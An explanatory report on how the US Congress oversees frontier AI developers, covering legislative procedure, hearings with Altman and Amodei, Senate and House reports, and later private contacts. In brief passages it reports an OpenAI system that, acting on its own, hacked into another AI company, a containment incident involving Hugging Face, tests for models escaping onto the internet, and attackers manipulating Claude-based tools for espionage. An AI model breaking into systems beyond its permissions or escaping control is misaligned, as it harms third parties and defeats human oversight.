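# Congress and the frontier AI companies: how US lawmakers of both parties approach AI risk, jobs and oversight

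## What can Congress do about AI companies?

The two chambers of the United States Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, must pass the same text before a bill reaches the president. Since 2023, members of Congress have had growing contact with the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Company leaders testify before committees, meet members in private and ask for regulation. Members question and investigate the companies and write bills about them. As of early December 2026, none of the main bills to oversee these companies has become law.

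### The companies, and two terms

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out tasks across many fields. The main ones are OpenAI, headed by Sam Altman, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, headed by Dario Amodei, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Each bill has its own legal definition of the group. California's 2025 law on frontier models covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company just below a threshold avoids the duties attached to it, which gives companies a reason to lobby over the definition.

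Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass harm, for example through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or systems that escape human control. The California law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Lawmakers disagree sharply over preempting state AI laws. Preemption can be temporary. In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

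### How members get information from a company

Most of Congress's dealings with companies rest on the company's consent.

| Means | Who starts it | Is there a published record? | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | A committee or subcommittee chair | Usually video, written testimony and a later transcript | Yes, unless the committee issues a subpoena |
| Closed briefing | A committee, a party group, a single member or the company | No | Yes |
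| Private meeting | Either side | No | Yes |
| Letter | Any member or group of members | Usually the letter; the reply only if someone releases it | Yes |
| Investigation | A committee, or a member acting alone | Only what the investigators choose to publish | Yes, while the requests remain voluntary |
| Subpoena | A committee, often through its chair | Only what the committee chooses to publish | Only with a valid privilege or other legal ground |

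At a hearing, each witness submits a long written statement, gives a short one aloud and then answers members' questions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Witnesses in investigative hearings often testify under oath, and they have fewer protections than defendants in a criminal trial. The service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) notes that they may decline to incriminate themselves but have no right to cross-examine other witnesses or present their own evidence. Corporations have no right against self-incrimination, so a company cannot use it to withhold documents, although its executives can use it to refuse to answer questions.

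Committees sometimes hold closed hearings. A House committee must close a hearing if a majority decides that testimony may "defame, degrade, or incriminate" someone, but it can later vote to release the testimony. Closed briefings differ because they leave no transcript to release. In mid-September 2026, House Democrats arranged a private session on AI, and Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, invited colleagues to a briefing with experts, according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

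The research service describes informal and voluntary contacts as the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. Private meetings are even harder to trace. Registered lobbyists file quarterly reports listing the bills they worked on and the chamber they contacted, but not which member they contacted or what was discussed. Public hearings are therefore probably a small and unrepresentative part of the contact between Congress and the companies.

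A single member can announce an investigation. Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened one into OpenAI in September 2026 after one of the company's AI systems, acting on its own, hacked into another AI company. A member can ask for documents and publicise a refusal, but only a committee or subcommittee can compel a company to comply. Some committees can also take depositions, which are interviews under oath that staff can conduct in private, without a member present. In the current Congress, every standing House committee except Rules has that power. Fewer Senate committees have it. The Congressional Research Service lists Commerce, but not Judiciary, among those that appear to.

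A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Most House committee chairs can issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, who leads the committee's minority members. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee can do so without the ranking member's consent. A company that considers a subpoena improper generally cannot ask a court to cancel it in advance, so it has to refuse and then raise its objection when Congress tries to enforce the order.

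Congress usually enforces a subpoena in one of two ways. It can refer a refusal to comply to the Justice Department as criminal contempt, a misdemeanour that carries a fine and up to a year in prison, or it can sue for a court order. A conviction punishes the witness but may not produce the documents, and the executive branch has repeatedly asserted that it may decide whether to prosecute at all, which matters when Congress and the president disagree about a company. A successful lawsuit is slower but more likely to get the files. If a committee instead demanded an AI company's files from its bank or cloud provider, the company could probably sue that third party to block the handover before any enforcement began.

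### Which committees have a claim on AI

Congress divides its work among committees by subject, and AI falls under several of them. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee has the broadest claim, since it covers consumer protection and the Commerce Department's standards agency, which works on testing AI models. Judiciary deals with antitrust, copyright, crime and legal liability. Banking handles export controls, including those on advanced chips that developers use to train models. The Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, or HELP, covers workers' issues, including the loss of jobs to AI.

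In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee covers consumer protection and much of interstate commerce. The Science Committee oversees federal civilian research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Homeland Security Committee covers cybersecurity and attacks on infrastructure.

The House and Senate differ in how they handle a bill that falls under more than one committee. The Speaker of the House, who leads the majority party there, sends it to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it and names one as primary. The others may work only on their own portions. The Senate almost always sends the whole bill to the committee responsible for its main subject. The way a bill is drafted can therefore determine which committee chair has power over it. A bill to create an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department would normally go to the Senate Commerce Committee,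 while a bill that lets injured people sue a developer would normally go to the Judiciary Committee.

Committee jurisdiction affects which members the companies need to see. A developer that wants a single set of federal rules has to persuade Senate Commerce and, in the House, both Energy and Commerce and Science. It will talk to other members about chip exports and still others about layoffs. Obernolte sits on both of those House committees and Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce, which helps explain why they were well placed to negotiate a draft. A member without a seat on the right committee can write letters or host a briefing but has no vote when the committee amends the bill. Several chairs can summon the same chief executive about different harms, but none can advance a broad legislative package alone.

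### From draft to law

Sponsors often begin with a discussion draft, which they release for comment before formally introducing a bill. The draft has no formal status under congressional rules, so companies, state officials and advocacy groups can press for changes before members commit to a version. Roll Call reported that a safety group immediately criticized the Obernolte–Trahan draft, saying it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

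A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters of any AI bill still pending then will have to introduce it again.

After a bill is referred to a committee, the chair decides whether the committee acts on it. Committees receive far more bills than they can take up, including dozens on AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A bill can advance without a hearing, but it normally needs a markup, the session at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win a majority, so members lobby over the date as well as the text. In August 2026, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September markup of the FRONTIER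 Act, one of the main oversight bills. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

In the House, the majority party's leaders largely choose which bills reach the floor. They can bring up a widely supported bill under "suspension of the rules", a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote to pass the bill. Most other bills need only a simple majority. The Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four, proposes the terms of debate for those bills.

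A Senate majority has much less control. Senators can filibuster, which means prolonging debate, or threatening to, to prevent a final vote. Ending a filibuster requires a vote called cloture. At least 16 senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths agree, usually 60 senators, up to 30 hours of further consideration follow before a final vote, which takes only a simple majority. Leaders may need cloture twice, once to bring the bill up and again to finish it. In practice, 41 senators can block a bill. They no longer have to keep talking on the floor to do so, as Mesa (2026) points out in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*.

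Budget reconciliation is the main exception to the Senate's 60-vote threshold for legislation. It allows bills on spending and taxes to pass with 51 votes, within strict limits on their content. A tax on AI companies might qualify, but a requirement to test models before release almost certainly would not.

If the chambers pass different versions, they trade amendments or appoint a conference committee, a temporary panel from both chambers, to negotiate a common text. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. A veto override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so sponsors usually have to accommodate the president earlier. This seriously constrains AI legislation. In September 2026 President Donald Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", the Associated Press reported.

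### Unanimous consent and the defence bill

A senator can bypass the Senate's slow procedures by asking for unanimous consent to take up or pass a bill, and the request succeeds if nobody objects. On 16 September 2026 Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this with his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their systems. Sen. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*). His objection blocked the request but did not defeat the bill, so Kennedy could ask again or the majority leader could seek 60 votes. But that same day Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the chance to act before the November elections as "essentially shut". Many objections never reach the floor because a senator tells the leader privately that an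 objection is coming, which is known as a hold, and the leader does not make the request.

Congress can also regulate AI companies through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, members try to attach proposals that cannot win floor time of their own. Senate rules generally allow amendments on unrelated subjects, and the House can waive its stricter rule. The fiscal 2027 bill left committee in the Senate on 16 June 2026 and passed the House on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also contains a water resources act and a forestry act.

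Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators tried to use the same defence bill to exempt AI companies from part of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A provision that survives the final negotiations can become law without a separate vote, because members who oppose it would have to reject the whole bill. This makes the few lawmakers who settle the final text unusually important to anyone who wants to add or remove a provision.

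### Who controls Congress before and after January 2027

Republicans hold both chambers and chair the committees until the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Mike Johnson is Speaker of the House and John Thune is Senate majority leader. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, which will end two years of unified Republican control (Associated Press, *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*, 2026). They took at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Associated Press, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, with Chuck Schumer of New York as leader (Rosenberg, *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises 'Economic Populism'*, 2026).

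Democratic chairs will then decide which AI bills get a markup and which executives to invite. If the House keeps its current rules, most of its chairs can subpoena a company without Republican agreement, but most Senate chairs will still need the ranking Republican's consent.

Passing legislation is harder, because even a united Democratic caucus will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Mesa reported that Schumer has not committed to keeping or ending the filibuster. Sens. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, have proposed a smaller change that would let bipartisan bills pass the Senate by simple majority. Their plan needs 67 votes, and Daines leaves the Senate in January. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need as many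 as 32 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

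## What did AI companies ask of Congress in 2023 and 2024, and what came of it?

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Senate to require safety testing of powerful AI models. Over the next year and a half, members of Congress held hearings and private forums and published two long policy reports, but did not pass a testing requirement. Democrats then controlled the Senate and Republicans controlled the House, so any bill needed votes from both parties.

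Both executives testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley was the ranking member.

### Altman's proposal for a licensing agency

Sam Altman testified on 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. He told senators that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold.

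Altman gave more detail when Sen. John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. He first proposed a federal agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke a developer's licence, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). Second, he proposed safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. A model would have to pass before its developer could release it. Third, he wanted experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit whether models met the standards.

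The industry disagreed on this. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside Altman, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. She proposed that the riskiest uses face the strictest rules and that companies assess the effects of their own systems. The third witness, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, said the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". He wanted independent scientists to examine systems before release, in something like a clinical trial.

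The law firm Pillsbury listed the Democratic senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among supporters of an agency, along with the Republican senator Lindsey Graham. Altman had moved away from the idea by May 2025, when he told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

Dario Amodei testified to senators on 25 July 2023 with two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. Within two to three years, AI might help people cause large-scale destruction, above all with biology. Later, highly autonomous systems might escape human control. He asked the senators to concentrate on the two-to-three-year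 risks.

Amodei based his forecast partly on the pace of progress. He said that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the effective computing power behind the leading models was growing roughly six- to twentyfold a year.

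The other basis was a six-month study that Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that is not available in textbooks or through a search engine, and the team examined whether AI models could supply it. The models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from that result to a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He only outlined the findings in public and offered senators a private briefing on the rest, so the public record contains too little to check his extrapolation.

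Amodei made three requests:

- **Supply-chain security.** Congress should protect chipmaking equipment, advanced chips and trained models from adversaries. Frontier AI developers, including Anthropic, should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards so that nobody can steal their models.
- **Testing and auditing.** Developers should have to test new models at regular points during training and again before release, and should release only those that pass. Tests for national security risks would come first.
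- **Measurement.** Congress should fund research on how to test AI, because the methods were far less mature than those for cars or aircraft. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, oversee the work.

Amodei acknowledged that rigorous standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He cared less than Altman about who would enforce them. In the hearing itself, he called himself "very agnostic" on whether to create an agency or extend the powers of existing ones (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He wanted quick action, and named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

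### What the senators asked

At the July hearing, Blumenthal asked about threats to the 2024 election, systems acting on their own, and whether companies should have to report serious failures. Amodei supported mandatory reporting and a way to recall models that passed their tests but later proved unsafe. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about faked political videos and scammers who clone a relative's voice.

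Republicans put more weight on corporate power and China. Hawley began by asking who owned Anthropic, citing press reports that Google had invested $300 million for a stake of at least 10%. Amodei said that sounded "broadly correct". Hawley argued that control of AI by a handful of companies was a serious problem in itself. He later asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of AI chips. Amodei replied that moving chip production to the United States would probably take five to seven years, and that he expected the most alarming uses of AI to arrive sooner. When Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, Russell said no.

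Members of both parties raised jobs but were concerned about different problems. At the May hearing Blumenthal called the displacement of millions of workers "perhaps the biggest nightmare". He quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was a tool that did "tasks, not jobs". He said it would eliminate some jobs entirely, but that better ones would replace them. He added that easing the change would require "mostly action by government".

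Marcus was less confident. He thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, would eventually replace a large share of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years. He also pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and that it was probably not employment. Axios (2023) predicted that lawmakers would quickly lose their goodwill towards AI executives if their districts lost jobs.

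Amodei devoted one sentence of his written testimony to employment, noting that its effects did not fit neatly into any of his three periods. Hawley raised the subject by citing a *Wall Street Journal* report on workers in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT, earning an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. He complained that a new American industry was repeating the old practice of outsourcing. Amodei said that Anthropic used AI to do some of this work and that, as far as he knew, at least 75% of its contractors' workers were in the United States and Canada. Blackburn spoke for musicians in Nashville, who feared that AI imitations would take their income.

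### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In early September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a US AI law, a short outline under five headings without the legal text of a bill. It followed hearings with Altman, Amodei and other witnesses, according to *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review 09/01/2023—09/08/2023* (2023). The table compares the text released by Blumenthal's office with what Altman and Amodei had proposed.

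| Subject | Altman, May 2023 | Amodei, July 2023 | Framework, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new licensing agency | New or existing; suggested NIST for testing | A new independent body that issues licences |
| Who is covered | Models above a capability threshold | New and more powerful models | Developers of advanced general-purpose models, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition |
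| Pre-release evaluation | Pass specific tests for dangerous abilities | Pass tests during training and before release | Maintain a testing programme as a licence condition; no pass mark given |
| Outside checks | Audits by independent experts | Tests by third parties and government specialists | Audits by the new body; data access for independent researchers |
| Supply chain | Not among his three steps | Protect equipment, chips and models; cybersecurity rules for developers | Export controls and sanctions; no cybersecurity rules for developers |
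| Research on testing | Not among his three steps | Public funding | No funding proposed |
| Lawsuits over harm | Not among his three steps | Not in his written requests | Injured people can sue; no Section 230 protection |
| Jobs | Mostly for government to handle | No specific proposal | The new body reports on employment effects |

The two senators came closest to Altman's position on licensing. Their framework left out the part of Amodei's plan that would have made testing meaningful. It included no money for measuring danger and no standard that a model must meet. Amodei had warned at the hearing that a regulator without reliable ways to measure danger would become a "rubber stamp".

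On legal liability, Blumenthal and Hawley went well beyond the companies' requests. They wanted people to be able to sue AI developers directly, and Congress to make clear that AI is not covered by Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Blumenthal said in July that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate" and that private lawsuits are a check on that. Regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry or some firms in it, is a particular risk with licensing, because firms that already hold licences gain if newcomers find them hard to get. The framework therefore also included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff.

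It is hard to tell how much of the framework came from the executives. Blumenthal had already called for mandatory testing, disclosure of risks, access for researchers and legal liability in his opening statement in May, before Altman spoke. The testimony probably influenced licensing most, since he had not mentioned it in that statement. By July he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", and he listed licensing among the points on which he saw a bipartisan consensus forming.

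Senator Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023. In his opening statement at a hearing on 12 September, he said that conversations with industry leaders such as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had encouraged him. He also conceded that mass unemployment was "an issue we don't deal with directly here". His office published the transcript as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

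The full licensing plan did not reach a vote. In December 2023, Hawley asked for unanimous consent to pass a separate, much shorter bill that he and Blumenthal had written to deny AI companies Section 230 protection. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the testing of advanced models with a new bill in 2025.

### Schumer's AI Insight Forums

While the subcommittee worked in public, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, separately formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Between 13 September and 6 December 2023 they held nine sessions called AI Insight Forums and invited every senator to attend. According to the group's final report, which lists them all, more than 150 outside experts took part.

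After a general opening session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, long-term risks, and national security.

The first forum drew the most attention because of its guests, who included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic sent a co-founder, Jack Clark. Of the 31 people on the list, 15 worked for technology companies and another, Bill Gates, used to run one. Three represented unions and three film or aerospace trade associations. Six came from civil rights groups and other nonprofits, and two from a think tank led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The remaining guest was a university researcher.

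Later sessions had a different balance of guests. The 15 guests at the workforce forum included five union representatives and four people from companies. None of the four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the companies that expected to build the most capable systems. OpenAI and Anthropic did send people to the forum on long-term risks, which Bengio, Russell, the investor Martin Casado and the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng also attended.

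The public could not watch the forums, and critics in both parties objected. Hawley said that senators had invited the largest technology companies to advise Congress on their own business and then shut the public out. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that executives could lobby the Senate in private without having to answer senators' questions in public. Schumer's side answered that the forums added to public committee hearings and did not replace them. The working group said the aim was "an unvarnished discussion" in which experts could challenge each other, with the four senators as moderators.

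The group did publish the guest lists, links to written statements and a short summary of each session. The summaries rarely attribute a view to anyone. According to the summary of the first forum, for example, everyone agreed that government had an important role in both encouraging AI and setting limits on it. Readers cannot tell from this which limits Altman or Zuckerberg would have accepted, the information senators needed most.

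### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

On 15 May 2024 the working group published its conclusions as a 31-page "roadmap", *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The senators listed subjects on which they saw some agreement and asked the committees to take them up, but did not include a bill.

Their most concrete proposal, set out in the roadmap, was a goal of spending "at least $32 billion per year" on non-defence AI. Roll Call (2024) also described the $32 billion as annual spending, but The Hill wrote of "$32 billion in funding by 2026", which could be read as a total over three years. The difference probably arose from the timetable, which came from a national commission that Schmidt had led. The commission had recommended $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and every year after that. The three-year total would have been $56 billion.

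On risk, the senators were much more tentative. They urged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards, but this had no legal force. They asked committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, and to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement" for evaluation before release. Amodei had asked Congress to impose that requirement ten months earlier. The senators' hesitation reflected disagreement among the experts at the forum on catastrophic risk, who "varied substantially" in how concerned they were. Most could agree only that more research was needed.

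The companies' requests for public investment got more support. The roadmap backed funding for NIST's testing work and its new AI Safety Institute. It also supported the National AI Research Resource, a shared facility for researchers that Anthropic had endorsed. On supply chains, the senators wanted committees to consider security features built into advanced chips and to decide when export controls should apply to AI models themselves.

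For workers, the group recommended training and retraining, including incentives for employers and for courses at community colleges. It welcomed a bill under which the Bureau of Labor Statistics would record the jobs that automation removed and created. It also asked for a policy framework in case general-purpose AI displaced workers on a large scale, but did not say what the framework should contain. It proposed no new payments to people who lost their jobs.

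Reviewers noticed the roadmap's lack of rules. The Hill wrote that it seemed to "sidestep" calls for new laws to regulate AI, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024), judged a comprehensive AI law unlikely in that Congress. Leaving the work to committees respected their jurisdiction but left no single chair responsible for producing a bill.

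### The House task force report of December 2024

The House took longer and was even more cautious. In February 2024 its leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Jay Obernolte chaired it, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. The task force published its report on 17 December 2024, making over 80 recommendations in more than 250 pages.

The members favoured small steps as problems became clear, and wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields, with a health regulator overseeing medical AI and a financial regulator overseeing its use in lending. This was close to IBM's position in May 2023 and far from the licensing agency Altman had proposed. None of the report's 15 subject chapters was devoted to catastrophic risk. The members discussed dangerous uses of AI mainly under national security, and they found only limited evidence for restricting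 open models, which anyone can download and modify. Amodei had told the Senate that the release of ever larger open models was on "a very dangerous path".

Their chapter on education and the workforce was mostly about preparing people to work with AI. It called for better science and mathematics teaching, wider understanding of AI, and more routes into technical jobs for people without a traditional degree.

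### What became law

When that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, it had not created a licensing agency or required pre-release evaluations or independent audits. AI developers faced no new federal liability for the harms that Blumenthal and Hawley had listed. The bills to establish the National AI Research Resource and to track automation's effect on jobs both lapsed, and Congress never came close to appropriating $32 billion a year.

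Congress did pass narrower measures. The annual defence acts of 2023 and 2024 included provisions on the military's use of AI. In December 2024 the Senate also approved the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House did not act in time, so sponsors reintroduced the bill, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The roadmap had supported such legislation, and the harm was already familiar to members and easy to describe in a statute.

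The executive branch came closer than Congress to giving the companies what they had asked for. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test their new models before release. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the testing agreements were voluntary.

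## How have company leaders and lawmakers met since 2025?

After Republicans won the Senate and the White House in November 2024, the heads of the AI companies changed what they asked for. Most of their known contacts with Congress since then have been private. The table lists the main ones.

| Date | Contact | Who asked for it | Lawmakers involved | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2025 | Altman and three other executives testify to Senate Commerce | The Republican chair | 10 Republicans, 12 Democrats | Transcript, video and written answers |
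| September 2025 | Anthropic's leaders visit Washington | Anthropic | Not named | Remarks to reporters |
| 4 December 2025 | Amodei meets senators | Anthropic | A bipartisan group, not named | A spokesperson's summary |
| 17 December 2025 | Anthropic and Google staff testify to House Homeland Security | Three Republican chairs | Two subcommittees | Transcript and written testimony |
| March 2026 | Anthropic meets House Homeland Security | Part of a committee series | Not named | Anonymous accounts |
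| April 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic give a briefing on cyber-capable models | Unclear | House Homeland Security staff | A press report |
| 13 May 2026 | Anthropic demonstrates its Mythos model | The committee | House Homeland Security members of both parties | Comments from an aide and an unnamed attendee |
| 3 June 2026 | Altman's round of congressional leaders | Unclear | One Republican, two Democrats and an independent named | His schedule |
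| 29 July 2026 | Altman previews a new model | OpenAI | Two Republicans and two Democrats named | Remarks to reporters |
| 29 September 2026 | White House lunch with AI executives | President Trump | Speaker Johnson | A press briefing and a joint commitment |
| 1 and 3 December 2026 | House and Senate question Jensen Huang of Nvidia | The investigating committees | Both parties | Transcript and video of the Senate session |

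### Altman's return to the Senate

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the May 2025 hearing to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). Altman testified with Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

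In 2023 Altman had proposed an agency to license powerful models. Cruz now asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI, on what he described as the European model. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Su and Smith agreed, and Intrator warned against a patchwork of rules.

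Cruz's wording encouraged that answer, but Altman was also unenthusiastic about a much milder proposal. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether NIST needed to set standards. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He preferred that the industry work out standards first and a government body adopt them afterwards.

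When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had become "more afraid" that regulation "could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works. Few senators in the room still held the position Altman was giving up. Cruz opened the hearing by attacking the audits and risk assessments in Biden's executive order, and Schatz said that nobody on his own side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval.

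Altman asked mainly for permits for electricity and data centres, more chip production in the United States, entry for skilled foreign researchers, and rules on training data that would not leave American companies behind foreign ones. Fortune described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential". Nine of them, including seven Democrats, sent him further questions in writing, and the committee published his answers.

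The transcript also includes references to earlier private contact. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, told the witnesses he had enjoyed "various conversations with each of you". Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said he had already talked to Altman's team.

### Anthropic's two visits in late 2025

Anthropic's leaders came to Washington in mid-September 2025. Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark told reporters they would press lawmakers and officials for export controls, national transparency rules and a federal policy on jobs lost to automation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025).

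Amodei had covered the same subjects at a company event just before the meetings. Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* quotes him as wanting "a very loose set of requirements" for developers, mainly openness about training and basic tests with public results. Anthropic, too, was now asking for less than in July 2023, when Amodei asked the Senate to make models pass tests before release, but it still wanted binding rules. On jobs, Amodei said he knew of no way to fully cushion the economic effect, but that people "deserve to know" it might be large.

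Anthropic's Dario Amodei returned to Washington on 4 December to repair relations with the White House. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that he met administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei had criticised a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

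Anthropic's spokesperson now emphasised a point on which the company and Trump agreed, "the importance of America and its democratic allies winning the AI race". In September Amodei had complained that some officials treated competition with China "like two companies fighting for a market". The spokesperson's statement did not contradict Amodei's, but it was easier for the administration to welcome.

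Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was lobbying in Washington the same week. He discussed chip exports with Trump and Republican lawmakers and told reporters that restrictions on sales had not slowed China's progress. Amodei was arguing that strong restrictions were needed to keep the American lead.

### A request for three chief executives

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a Chinese espionage campaign. Three Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino of New York, Andy Ogles of Tennessee and Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma, asked Amodei to testify (House Homeland Security Committee, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). In their letter, they noted that the attackers had manipulated tools based on Claude to automate substantial parts of the operation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). They also invited Thomas Kurian, who runs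 Google Cloud, and Eddy Zervigon, who heads the smaller company Quantum Xchange (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack*, 2025).

Only Zervigon came in person. The witness list in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025) shows that Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, a group that looks for dangerous abilities in its models. Google sent Royal Hansen, a vice-president responsible for privacy, safety and security engineering. The fourth witness was Michael Coates, a founding partner of Seven Hill Ventures. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, later put written questions to all four, according to the committee's official record.

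Graham and Hansen may well have known more than their chief executives about how such attacks work, but the committee lost the chance to publicly question the people who decide when a company releases a model and how much it spends on safeguards.

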